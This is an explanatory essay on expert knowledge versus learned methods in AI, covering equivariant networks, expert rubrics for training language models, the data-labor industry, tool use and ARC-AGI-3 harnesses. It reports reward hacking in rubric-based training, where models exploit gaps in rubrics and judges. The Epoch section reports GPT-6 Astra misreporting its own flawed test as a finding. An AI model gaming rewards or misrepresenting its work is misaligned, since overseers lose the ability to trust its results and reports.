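AlphaFold 2's structure-building stage treats neighboring amino acids as separate pieces, even though they are always bonded to each other. The chain can come apart during this stage, so each piece can move into place without dragging the rest along. A penalty for broken bonds applies only late in training, and only the final cleanup step enforces the bonds exactly. Enforcing them from the start would have made the search harder.

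Another explanation is that equivariant networks contain the symmetry in a cut-down form. They describe an atom's surroundings with a series of directional patterns, from simple arrows to finer shapes with many lobes. Finer patterns require so much more computation that designers usually stop the series early. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, show that stopping early can make learning difficult. In a gold crystal, each atom's neighbors are arranged so evenly that the coarser patterns almost cancel out. A network that has only those patterns must multiply tiny numbers by huge, rapidly changing factors.

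To test this, they trained PET and MACE, an equivariant network, on a single arrangement of 64 gold atoms and evaluated them on 99 others. MACE's predictions of the finer details were often no better than predicting zero when its series stopped too early, but it succeeded when the series was long enough. PET, which has no such series, predicted almost everything well. In this case, the obstacle was the shortened series rather than the symmetry itself. Shortening the series hurt MACE partly by making training harder, as Cranmer's explanation would suggest.

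chaitjo gives two further explanations in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*. The first is that transformers run so efficiently on current chips that they get many more training steps for the same budget. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested this by comparing models at equal training time as well as at equal numbers of operations. The equivariant networks kept their steeper slopes in both comparisons, so speed alone did not let the plain network catch up, though it may still have helped PET. The second explanation is that a diffusion model spends most of its steps on noisy arrangements that are not real molecules, for which exact symmetry matters less. That could account for AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold, but not for PET, which does well without diffusion.

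If broken symmetry causes an unconstrained model's mistakes, averaging its predictions over all orientations should correct them. Abbott and colleagues tested this on PET's predictions of how 7,184 molecules absorb and scatter light. The average match with the correct answers was at least 0.994 out of 1, about the same as an equivariant model's. For one of the few bad predictions, the match varied from 0.80 to 0.99 as the molecule turned, yet the average over all orientations was no closer to the correct answer. Averaging clearly helped only one molecule. Most of the failures involved chemistry that was rare in the training data, such as a family of phosphorus compounds with a single training example. An equivariant network would have given the same answer in every orientation, but symmetry contains no information about how phosphorus behaves.

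Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, try to base such choices on measurement rather than guesswork. They track how well each layer of a network has learned the symmetry, then add only the built-in knowledge needed where the network falls short. They found that one addition, a more detailed description of directions in the input, was necessary when a network had to learn a single complicated directional quantity on its own, but made little difference when the network also learned simpler quantities.

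## Language models taught by paid experts

Nobody can write down exactly what makes a diagnosis sound or a contract safe to sign, the way rotational symmetry can be written as a short equation. The companies that build language models therefore pay doctors and lawyers to demonstrate such work and to grade the models' attempts. They do this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing.

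### How the experts' knowledge gets in

Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes what AI companies buy from Mercor, a supplier of expert labor:

- An expert writes a complete answer to a task, such as a legal analysis, and the model learns to imitate it.
- An expert ranks several answers that a model gave to the same question. A second network learns to predict such rankings, and its predictions become the reward in reinforcement learning.
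- An expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Another language model, the judge, marks answers against the list, and the score is the reward.
- Developers build a simulated workplace, such as a help desk with tickets and customer records. The model carries out a job there over many steps, and automatic graders score the outcome.

Ranking answers is the easiest task for an expert, because she can prefer one without knowing why. To write a rubric, she has to put her reasons into words, which brings back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. AI companies accept this because most professional work has no automatic test. Models can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can run their code to see whether it works. No simple program can tell whether a financial analysis is any good, so companies use rubrics instead. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese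 article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote questions, then ideal answers, then exhaustive lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours.

### A rubric reward in numbers

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that he has had chest pressure and an ache in his left arm for half an hour, and asks whether an antacid would help. A physician writes four criteria for grading answers, one of which deducts points. The model then produces four different answers, and the judge grades each one against the criteria.

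| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | +6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | +4 | No | No | No | No |
| Suggests taking an antacid and waiting | −8 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Score | | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
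| Difference from the average | | −0.10 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.20 |

The scores use the formula from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical cases with expert rubrics. It divides the points an answer earns, minus any penalties, by the total positive points available (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Answer A therefore scores (10 + 6 − 8)/20 = 0.40.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the average for the same question, here 0.50, and usually divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Training then makes answers like B more likely and answers like A and D less likely. The criteria are never part of the model's input and affect its parameters only through the scores. They are not used after training, whereas MYCIN applied its physicians' rules to every patient.

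The judge can also award points for information that the answer doesn't contain, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit". If the judge wrongly credits answer A with the warning about driving, A's score rises to 0.60 and the average to 0.55. Training now makes A more likely, even though A suggests waiting for an antacid to work. *MetaRubric* found that correcting a single wrong award can reverse the direction of training.

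### The size of the industry

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. According to Contrary Research, they earned an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, and some specialists earned up to $200. A year later, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports. That rate gives an idea of what scarce expertise now costs, but an advertised rate for one profession doesn't show that average pay has risen.

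Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. About 91 percent of it came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. If contractors still averaged $85 an hour, their share paid for 4.8 million hours, or about 2,400 person-years of full-time work, compared with the roughly 2,000 person-years that Cyc's editors put in over four decades.

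Surge AI and Scale AI are also large suppliers. Contrary Research puts Surge AI's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion and Scale AI's at about $870 million, though some of this paid for simpler labeling that needs no expert. AI companies therefore probably spend several billion dollars a year on human-made data. Investors expect this spending to last. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier.

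The experts' work is getting harder, because a question that the model already answers well teaches it little. The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* quotes an expert who could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model could not do. With GPT-5, in 2025, he managed one or two. This is one person's experience, but models have improved a great deal since, so the problem is probably worse now. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a company that designs simulated workplaces, where a task can be hard because it is long, even if it requires no obscure facts. Mercor is also looking for other customers, such as banks that want to test and train models on their own work. It expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

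### A second expert-system era?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large fraction of recent progress credited to better algorithms came from better data, including data that experts are paid to write. He calls this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Programmers used to turn experts' thinking into code, whereas experts now supply worked examples of it for a model to imitate. He thinks companies' need for so many examples suggests that the models still lack something essential to learning.

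It is hard to test how much of the progress came from data. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, cited in the LessWrong discussion *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, seems to contradict Millidge's claim but barely tests it. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to train a model to a given level fell by an estimated factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues could attribute a factor of 6,930 to particular improvements in algorithms, which leaves a factor of only about three for data and everything else. However, they measured how well models predict text, while expert data mostly improves how well models do particular jobs, and most of the spending on expert data came after 2023.

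The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shares Millidge's suspicion. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that people don't have to practice using every piece of software they might need at work. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was easy to train for. Patel replies that it makes no sense to build a training program for one laboratory's slides, then another for the next small task, when a new employee would pick these things up on the job.

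Patel's later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, explains why the method can still be worth the cost. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that a frontier model trains on up to a million times as much text as a person hears and reads by adulthood. But a company trains the model once and can spread the cost over billions of conversations, whereas DEC could spread the cost of XCON's rules only over its own orders. The essay is about learning efficiency, and an inefficient learner can still reach expert level if someone pays for enough examples.

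In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) argues that Sutton's warning against built-in knowledge leaves a giant loophole because it does not mention training data. A chess program can generate its own training games, but people have to write the text a language model learns from, and text written by another model depends on the same human sources. In her view, larger models have therefore made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge. She compares choosing training data to suit a benchmark with the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. Developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead, which covers common cases well, but nobody knows which rare ones are missing.

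Sutton partly agrees. Rogers quotes him as saying on Patel's podcast that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Sutton leaves open whether they are an example of the bitter lesson, and asks whether they will run out of human data and lose to systems that learn from experience.

Rogers is right that language models depend on human writing, but she goes too far in claiming that people are the only possible source of good data. AlphaProof learned from millions of its own attempts because Lean could check them, and language models learn programming in much the same way. Her claim holds best where only people can judge the result. She also argues that developers will keep needing new contributions because the world changes, and that they will get good ones only if they treat contributors well. The industry doesn't always do so. One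 writer in the 凤凰网 article lost her project without warning two days after she started.

Whether any of this counts as encoding knowledge depends on its form. A medical textbook in the pretraining data is not encoded knowledge in the way MYCIN's rules were, because its author wrote it for students and the model learned from it. A rubric comes much closer, because a physician writes explicit conditions, with numerical weights, for a machine to apply. Millidge's comparison therefore fits rubrics better than it fits the worked examples he had in mind.

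The main reply to Millidge is that a model generalizes from examples, whereas an expert system only executes its rules. XCON's rule about multiplexers was useless for disk drives. Training on the chest-pain rubric changes parameters that the model also uses for questions about strokes, so it may become more likely to recommend an ambulance for strokes too. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that models already improve at things nobody trained them on, citing Anthropic's Claude getting better at the video game Pokémon. If such improvements become more common as training grows more varied, each new skill will need fewer experts. The commenter concedes that these improvements are hard to verify because companies reveal little about their training data.

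Generalization also makes a mistake harder to correct than a wrong entry in DXplain's knowledge base. A developer who corrects a rubric must retrain the model and can't be sure which other answers will change.

### What experts' rubrics add

Scoring an answer on separate criteria seems to work better than giving it one overall score. *AdaRubric* (2026) trained models to carry out tasks on simulated websites. After 3,000 training steps, a model rewarded with a single score from GPT-4 completed 18.7 percent of the tasks. Models rewarded on separate criteria completed 24.9 or 27.4 percent, depending on how the criteria were combined. A language model wrote those criteria, so the gain came from splitting up the score and not from expert knowledge.

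*Autorubric* (2026) used expert-curated criteria, about seven for each of 402 prompts. Training a small model on four-fifths of the prompts raised its average score on the rest from 0.756 to 0.795. This modest gain is probably overstated, because the researchers saved ten versions of the model during training and reported the one that scored best on those same test prompts. The paper also compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so it doesn't show whether a cheaper reward would have worked as well.

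There is less evidence on whether the gains carry over to other fields. *Autorubric* drew its test prompts from the same collection as its training prompts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly used 4,000 HealthBench cases for training and the other 1,000 for testing. Experiments like these can show that a model has learned more than the answers to particular questions, but not whether training on medical rubrics also helps it write better contracts.

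Experts would matter less if models could write the rubrics, and models are getting close. In *AdaRubric*, five specialists rated rubrics for 60 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rubric | Relevance | Lack of overlap between criteria | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Written by a model | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The largest gap was in completeness. The model sometimes left out unusual situations that the experts remembered, such as a website that limits how often a program may send requests. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine, where models captured the general intent of a question but missed many of the detailed clinical criteria that people had written. Written rules also helped MYCIN with rare cases.

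Small omissions in a rubric can matter a lot in training, because a model scored against it thousands of times tends to learn to exploit them. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a model-written rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital city, so an answer that adds a false statement still earns full marks. Experts' rubrics have gaps too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found the same patterns of exploitation with HealthBench's rubrics as with its own custom ones, though the patterns were weaker with HealthBench. That may be because about 23 percent of HealthBench's criteria require an answer to leave something out, compared with 9 percent of the custom ones.

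Researchers are now automating more of the rubric writing. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a model write several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, and then add and remove criteria after seeing how sample answers score. Its scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9 percent better than the best competing automatic method's did. A model trained on these rubrics also did 4.5 percent better on HealthBench than one trained on a competing method's. Both sets of rubrics were written automatically, so the HealthBench result doesn't show how much better experts' rubrics would have been. The researchers work for Handshake AI, which sells expert labor and so has little to gain from making experts look unnecessary.

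*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require experts to state their criteria. Like Meta-DENDRAL, which learned its chemical rules from examples, the method starts from finished work, such as published academic papers and prize-winning fiction. It trains a program to write rubrics that score the experts' text as far above a model's as possible. The model then trains on those rubrics, and the cycle repeats until the program can no longer find a difference. The method brought large gains in three kinds of writing, although its developers acknowledge that the learned rubrics don't yet fully capture expert quality.

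### How close models are to professional standards

Tests of professional work also rely on experts' rubrics, and some come from the companies that sell training data. One is Mercor's APEX, which has tasks from banking, consulting, law and medicine. Each task takes a professional one to eight hours and is graded on 29 criteria on average. Contrary Research reports that GPT-5 scored 64.2 percent in October 2025. In a harder version in January 2026, where models had to navigate simulated offices, every model completed less than a quarter of the tasks. Both results predate the current models.

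Full freelance projects are even harder for AI systems. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on paid jobs from freelance platforms by whether a client would accept the result. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects in late 2025 and under 5 percent by mid-2026. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in such tests are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to mean that a model could replace an employee.

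The newest models are much better than earlier ones. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in some parts of many tasks. He adds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to put into a rubric.

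Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, where it knew exactly what it would accept. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected any of the models' work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented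 this as an important finding about those models.

A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Epoch had already dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to the model.

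## Language models with symbolic tools and task-specific setups

Rubrics influence a language model only during training. Developers can also improve a finished model's results without changing its parameters, by letting it call symbolic tools or by improving its setup. The setup, often called a harness, is the program that feeds the model information and carries out its actions. It may contain a lot of hand-written knowledge about one task, or none.

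### How a model uses a symbolic tool

A tool call usually goes like this:

1. The setup lists the available tools in the model's input and explains how to call them.
2. The model writes a request in the tool's own language. For an interpreter, this is program code. A planner needs the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, each with its conditions and effects. A solver needs equations or logical constraints.
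3. The tool carries out the request by fixed rules, without any help from the model.
4. The result, or an error message, goes back into the model's input as text. The model then answers or tries again.

Language models that write proofs for Lean follow the same loop. Most mistakes occur at the second step, when the model describes the wrong problem, or at the fourth, when it misreads the result.

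The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of rings of different sizes, illustrates what the tool adds. The player must move the stack to another peg, one ring at a time, without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. To move n rings, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest ring to the target peg, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, which is 7 moves for three rings and 1,023 for ten.

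A model that lists the moves itself has to get all 1,023 right. If it gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time, it will finish without a mistake in only 36 percent of attempts. With an interpreter, it can write this instead:

```
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("ring", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

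move(10, "A", "B", "C")
```

Changing the 10 to 15 makes the program produce 32,767 moves without making it harder to write. Its seven lines are also much easier to check than the full list of moves. However, many programming textbooks include this program, so a model that writes it may only be reproducing it from its training data.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out many intermediate steps before answering. The models had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles without running any code. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy was high with a few disks and fell to about zero by ten. Including the algorithm in the instructions made little difference. Marcus called the paper "a knockout blow for LLMs" and concluded that language models cannot replace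 well-specified conventional algorithms.

Critics replied that the test limited how much the models could write. The limit was 64,000 tokens, and each move takes roughly ten tokens. That is enough for 12 rings, which need 4,095 moves, but not for 13, which need 8,191. So the largest puzzles were impossible however well a model reasoned. But ten rings need only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit is a poor explanation for failures at that size.

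Others objected that the test had banned the obvious method, writing a program. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, reported that models could write one for 15 rings. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, points out that this reply was AI-generated, full of errors and written as a joke. He is right about the reply, but whether the objection is sound doesn't depend on who made it.

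Apple's experiment is decent evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure on their own, though few people could list 1,023 moves correctly either. Both sides think that a conventional program should do the repetitive part, but they disagree about whether a model that needs one has a fundamental flaw.

### A robot with and without a planner

In 2026, Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University gave a robot the same puzzle, with blocks instead of rings. They compared a hybrid system with two vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the hybrid, neural networks recognized patterns and a symbolic planner worked out the moves.

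| System | Three blocks | Four blocks (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned model | 34% | 0% |
| Hybrid with a planner | 95% | 78% |

The planner made the robot far more reliable on this task. Training the learned models also took nearly 100 times as much energy as training the system with the planner.

The learned models may have done so much worse on four blocks partly because the task is longer. Three blocks take at least 7 moves and four take at least 15. If the best learned model's errors were independent, its three-block score implies that it got about 86 percent of its moves right, and at that rate it would finish the four-block task only 10 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, the hybrid would finish it 90 percent of the time, but it also did somewhat worse than that.

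The puzzle also suits a planner unusually well, because it has exact rules and few possible positions. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was "purpose-built" and says he would prefer a general system that could work out for itself what each task needs. People had decided in advance that a planner would choose the Tufts robot's moves.

The benefit was smaller on more ordinary tasks. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that turns an instruction into a series of simple steps and tracks which one the robot has reached. On ten tasks that involved picking up, moving and placing objects, the controller succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for a purely learned controller. Its movement network also received extra training on successful attempts, so the symbolic plan may not account for the whole gain.

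### ARC-AGI-3 and the memory of a model

In the robot studies, the systems differed in both their networks and their symbolic parts. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can play with different setups. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more actions than a typical person who completed it on a first try. Many people miss this standard on at least one level, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

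Language models initially performed poorly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent. The low score puzzled its developers because the model had already solved an open problem in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes that the company found in the setup. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act, and the setup discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI changed the setup to keep the reasoning and replaced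 the deletion with compaction, which summarizes old material. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls a "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. Most of the scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

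| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

The last row is less certain than the others. Another report puts Fable 5.2 at 79 percent on the standard setup. The 97.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't name the setup. The table's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapted scores, which suggests that the 97.7 percent is an adapted score too.

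The adapted setup contains no game rules, planner or interpreter. It only keeps the model from losing its earlier reasoning. The 30 points that GPT-6.2 Astra gains from it are therefore evidence about memory and don't support encoding knowledge. If anything, a score of 100 percent on unfamiliar games, with nothing about them written in by hand, is evidence against the need to encode knowledge.

Memory also reduced computation. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapted setup and $26,000 with the standard one. Even with extended reasoning turned off, the model scored 96.7 percent with the adapted setup, well above its best result with the standard one.

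ARC Prize keeps the standard setup so that people can compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also thinks that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize also gave fairness as its reason when OpenAI first published its higher scores. OpenAI replies that its own setup is closer to how people actually use its models. Both setups are sensible ways to test models, though they measure different things.

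The adapted setup makes the model's work harder to check. In the standard setup, ARC Prize can read the notes the model carries from one move to the next, but the reasoning that the adapted setup preserves is hidden, even from ARC Prize.

### Setups that prescribe a method

Other setups for ARC-AGI-3 do include a symbolic component. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema requires a model to decide which objects the grid contains, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves by running it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games with Schema, compared with 13 percent with the standard setup. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99 percent with Schema.

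The gain is very large, though two choices inflate it somewhat. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to replay every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. They also used the public games, which anyone can study while designing a setup. Gains from a setup designed that way may not carry over to other games. An earlier setup from Duke University, whose designers had worked with a handful of public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

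In Schema, people encoded a way of investigating games, and the model had to discover the rules of each game. This is close to the "meta-methods" that Sutton recommends.

A public contest tested similar methods on hidden games with limited hardware. ARC Prize gave its first milestone award to "The Duck", by Tufa Labs, in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs later won the contest with 72.56 percent, as Faisal reports. Another entry scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, explains that this entry's agents test guesses about a game with a few moves at a time. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can consult later.

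Open models without such help do far worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, scores under 6 percent in ARC Prize's table. The comparison is rough because the games and models differ, and Frieder credits his result to many design and training choices rather than any single component. But a good setup clearly lets a modest model score much higher than it usually does.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

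In a post on X in May 2026, Marcus (2026) called AI companies' use of setups and neuro-symbolic tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. He was referring to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write, run and correct programs. In September, when ARC Prize described how GPT-6 Astra plays, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds explicit symbolic models of the world.

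Astra's notes and programs are good evidence that neural networks sometimes need explicit symbols. Its notes on one game recorded the length of each mechanism and the coordinates of its controls, in a shorthand the model had made up. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test with a code interpreter, Astra wrote a small library of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added one for combat and another that predicted where the patrols would go. A further program compared the predictions with what happened.

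But Astra wrote those programs, not anyone at OpenAI or ARC Prize. It worked out the rules about guards and patrols by playing, whereas in an expert system people would have written them. The interpreter that ran the programs is a general tool, and the model decided when to use it and what to run. The case therefore supports Marcus's view that good reasoning involves symbols, but not the view that experts have to supply the knowledge. Sutton could also cite it, since a general learning method with a lot of computation produced symbolic models by itself.

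The 99.9 percent result also came from the adapted setup, where Astra had no interpreter and kept its shorthand as ordinary text. Whether this counts as a neuro-symbolic system depends mostly on the definition. It fits Kautz's first class, networks that take symbols as input and produce symbols as output, but so does every other language model.

Some tools contain expert knowledge. When a language model sends a patient's findings to DXplain, it draws on medical knowledge encoded over 40 years, and specialist software for chemistry or engineering contains formulas that experts wrote. Whether tool use counts as evidence for encoding expert knowledge therefore depends on what the tool contains.

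Marcus asks how robust Astra's symbolic models are, and he expected Astra to do best where a program can verify the answer. The games of ARC-AGI-3 are a favorable case because they have fixed rules and a definite end. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds a related weakness in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. An interpreter can't help with that, because it runs whatever program the model gives it.

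### Do hand-built setups lose their value?

By Sutton's argument, setups like Schema should help for a while and then become unnecessary. On ARC-AGI-3 this seems to have taken about two months. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol needed detailed instructions to write down a game's rules, test them and plan with them. By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing much of this without being told. It scored 99.9 percent on games its developers had not seen, so a hand-built method could add almost nothing to the score.

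This comparison isn't controlled, because the two results come from different sets of games and Astra had its reasoning preserved, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not in its 13 percent run. But GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38 percent with its reasoning preserved, so most of the later improvement probably came from the model. A better test would run the same setup with each new model and measure how much the setup adds each time.

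Memory has kept its value better. Among OpenAI's models, the gap between the adapted and standard setups went from 25 points to 37 and then to 30, with no clear trend. The gap will have to shrink if standard scores keep rising, since no adapted score can exceed 100. But even a very capable model has to remember what it was doing, though it may not need instructions on how to investigate a game.

Cost gives developers another reason to keep hand-built setups. Breunig points out in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* that computation is limited, and that slightly lower accuracy at a fraction of the price is often the better choice. One of his examples is Stockfish, which runs on a phone. He also advises developers to consider which parts of their work a better model might soon make redundant. Frieder's system fits his argument because it scored about 76 percent in nine hours on a single card,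 although the nine hours don't include training the model. A company that runs the same task millions of times could save enough to justify a setup that the best models no longer need.
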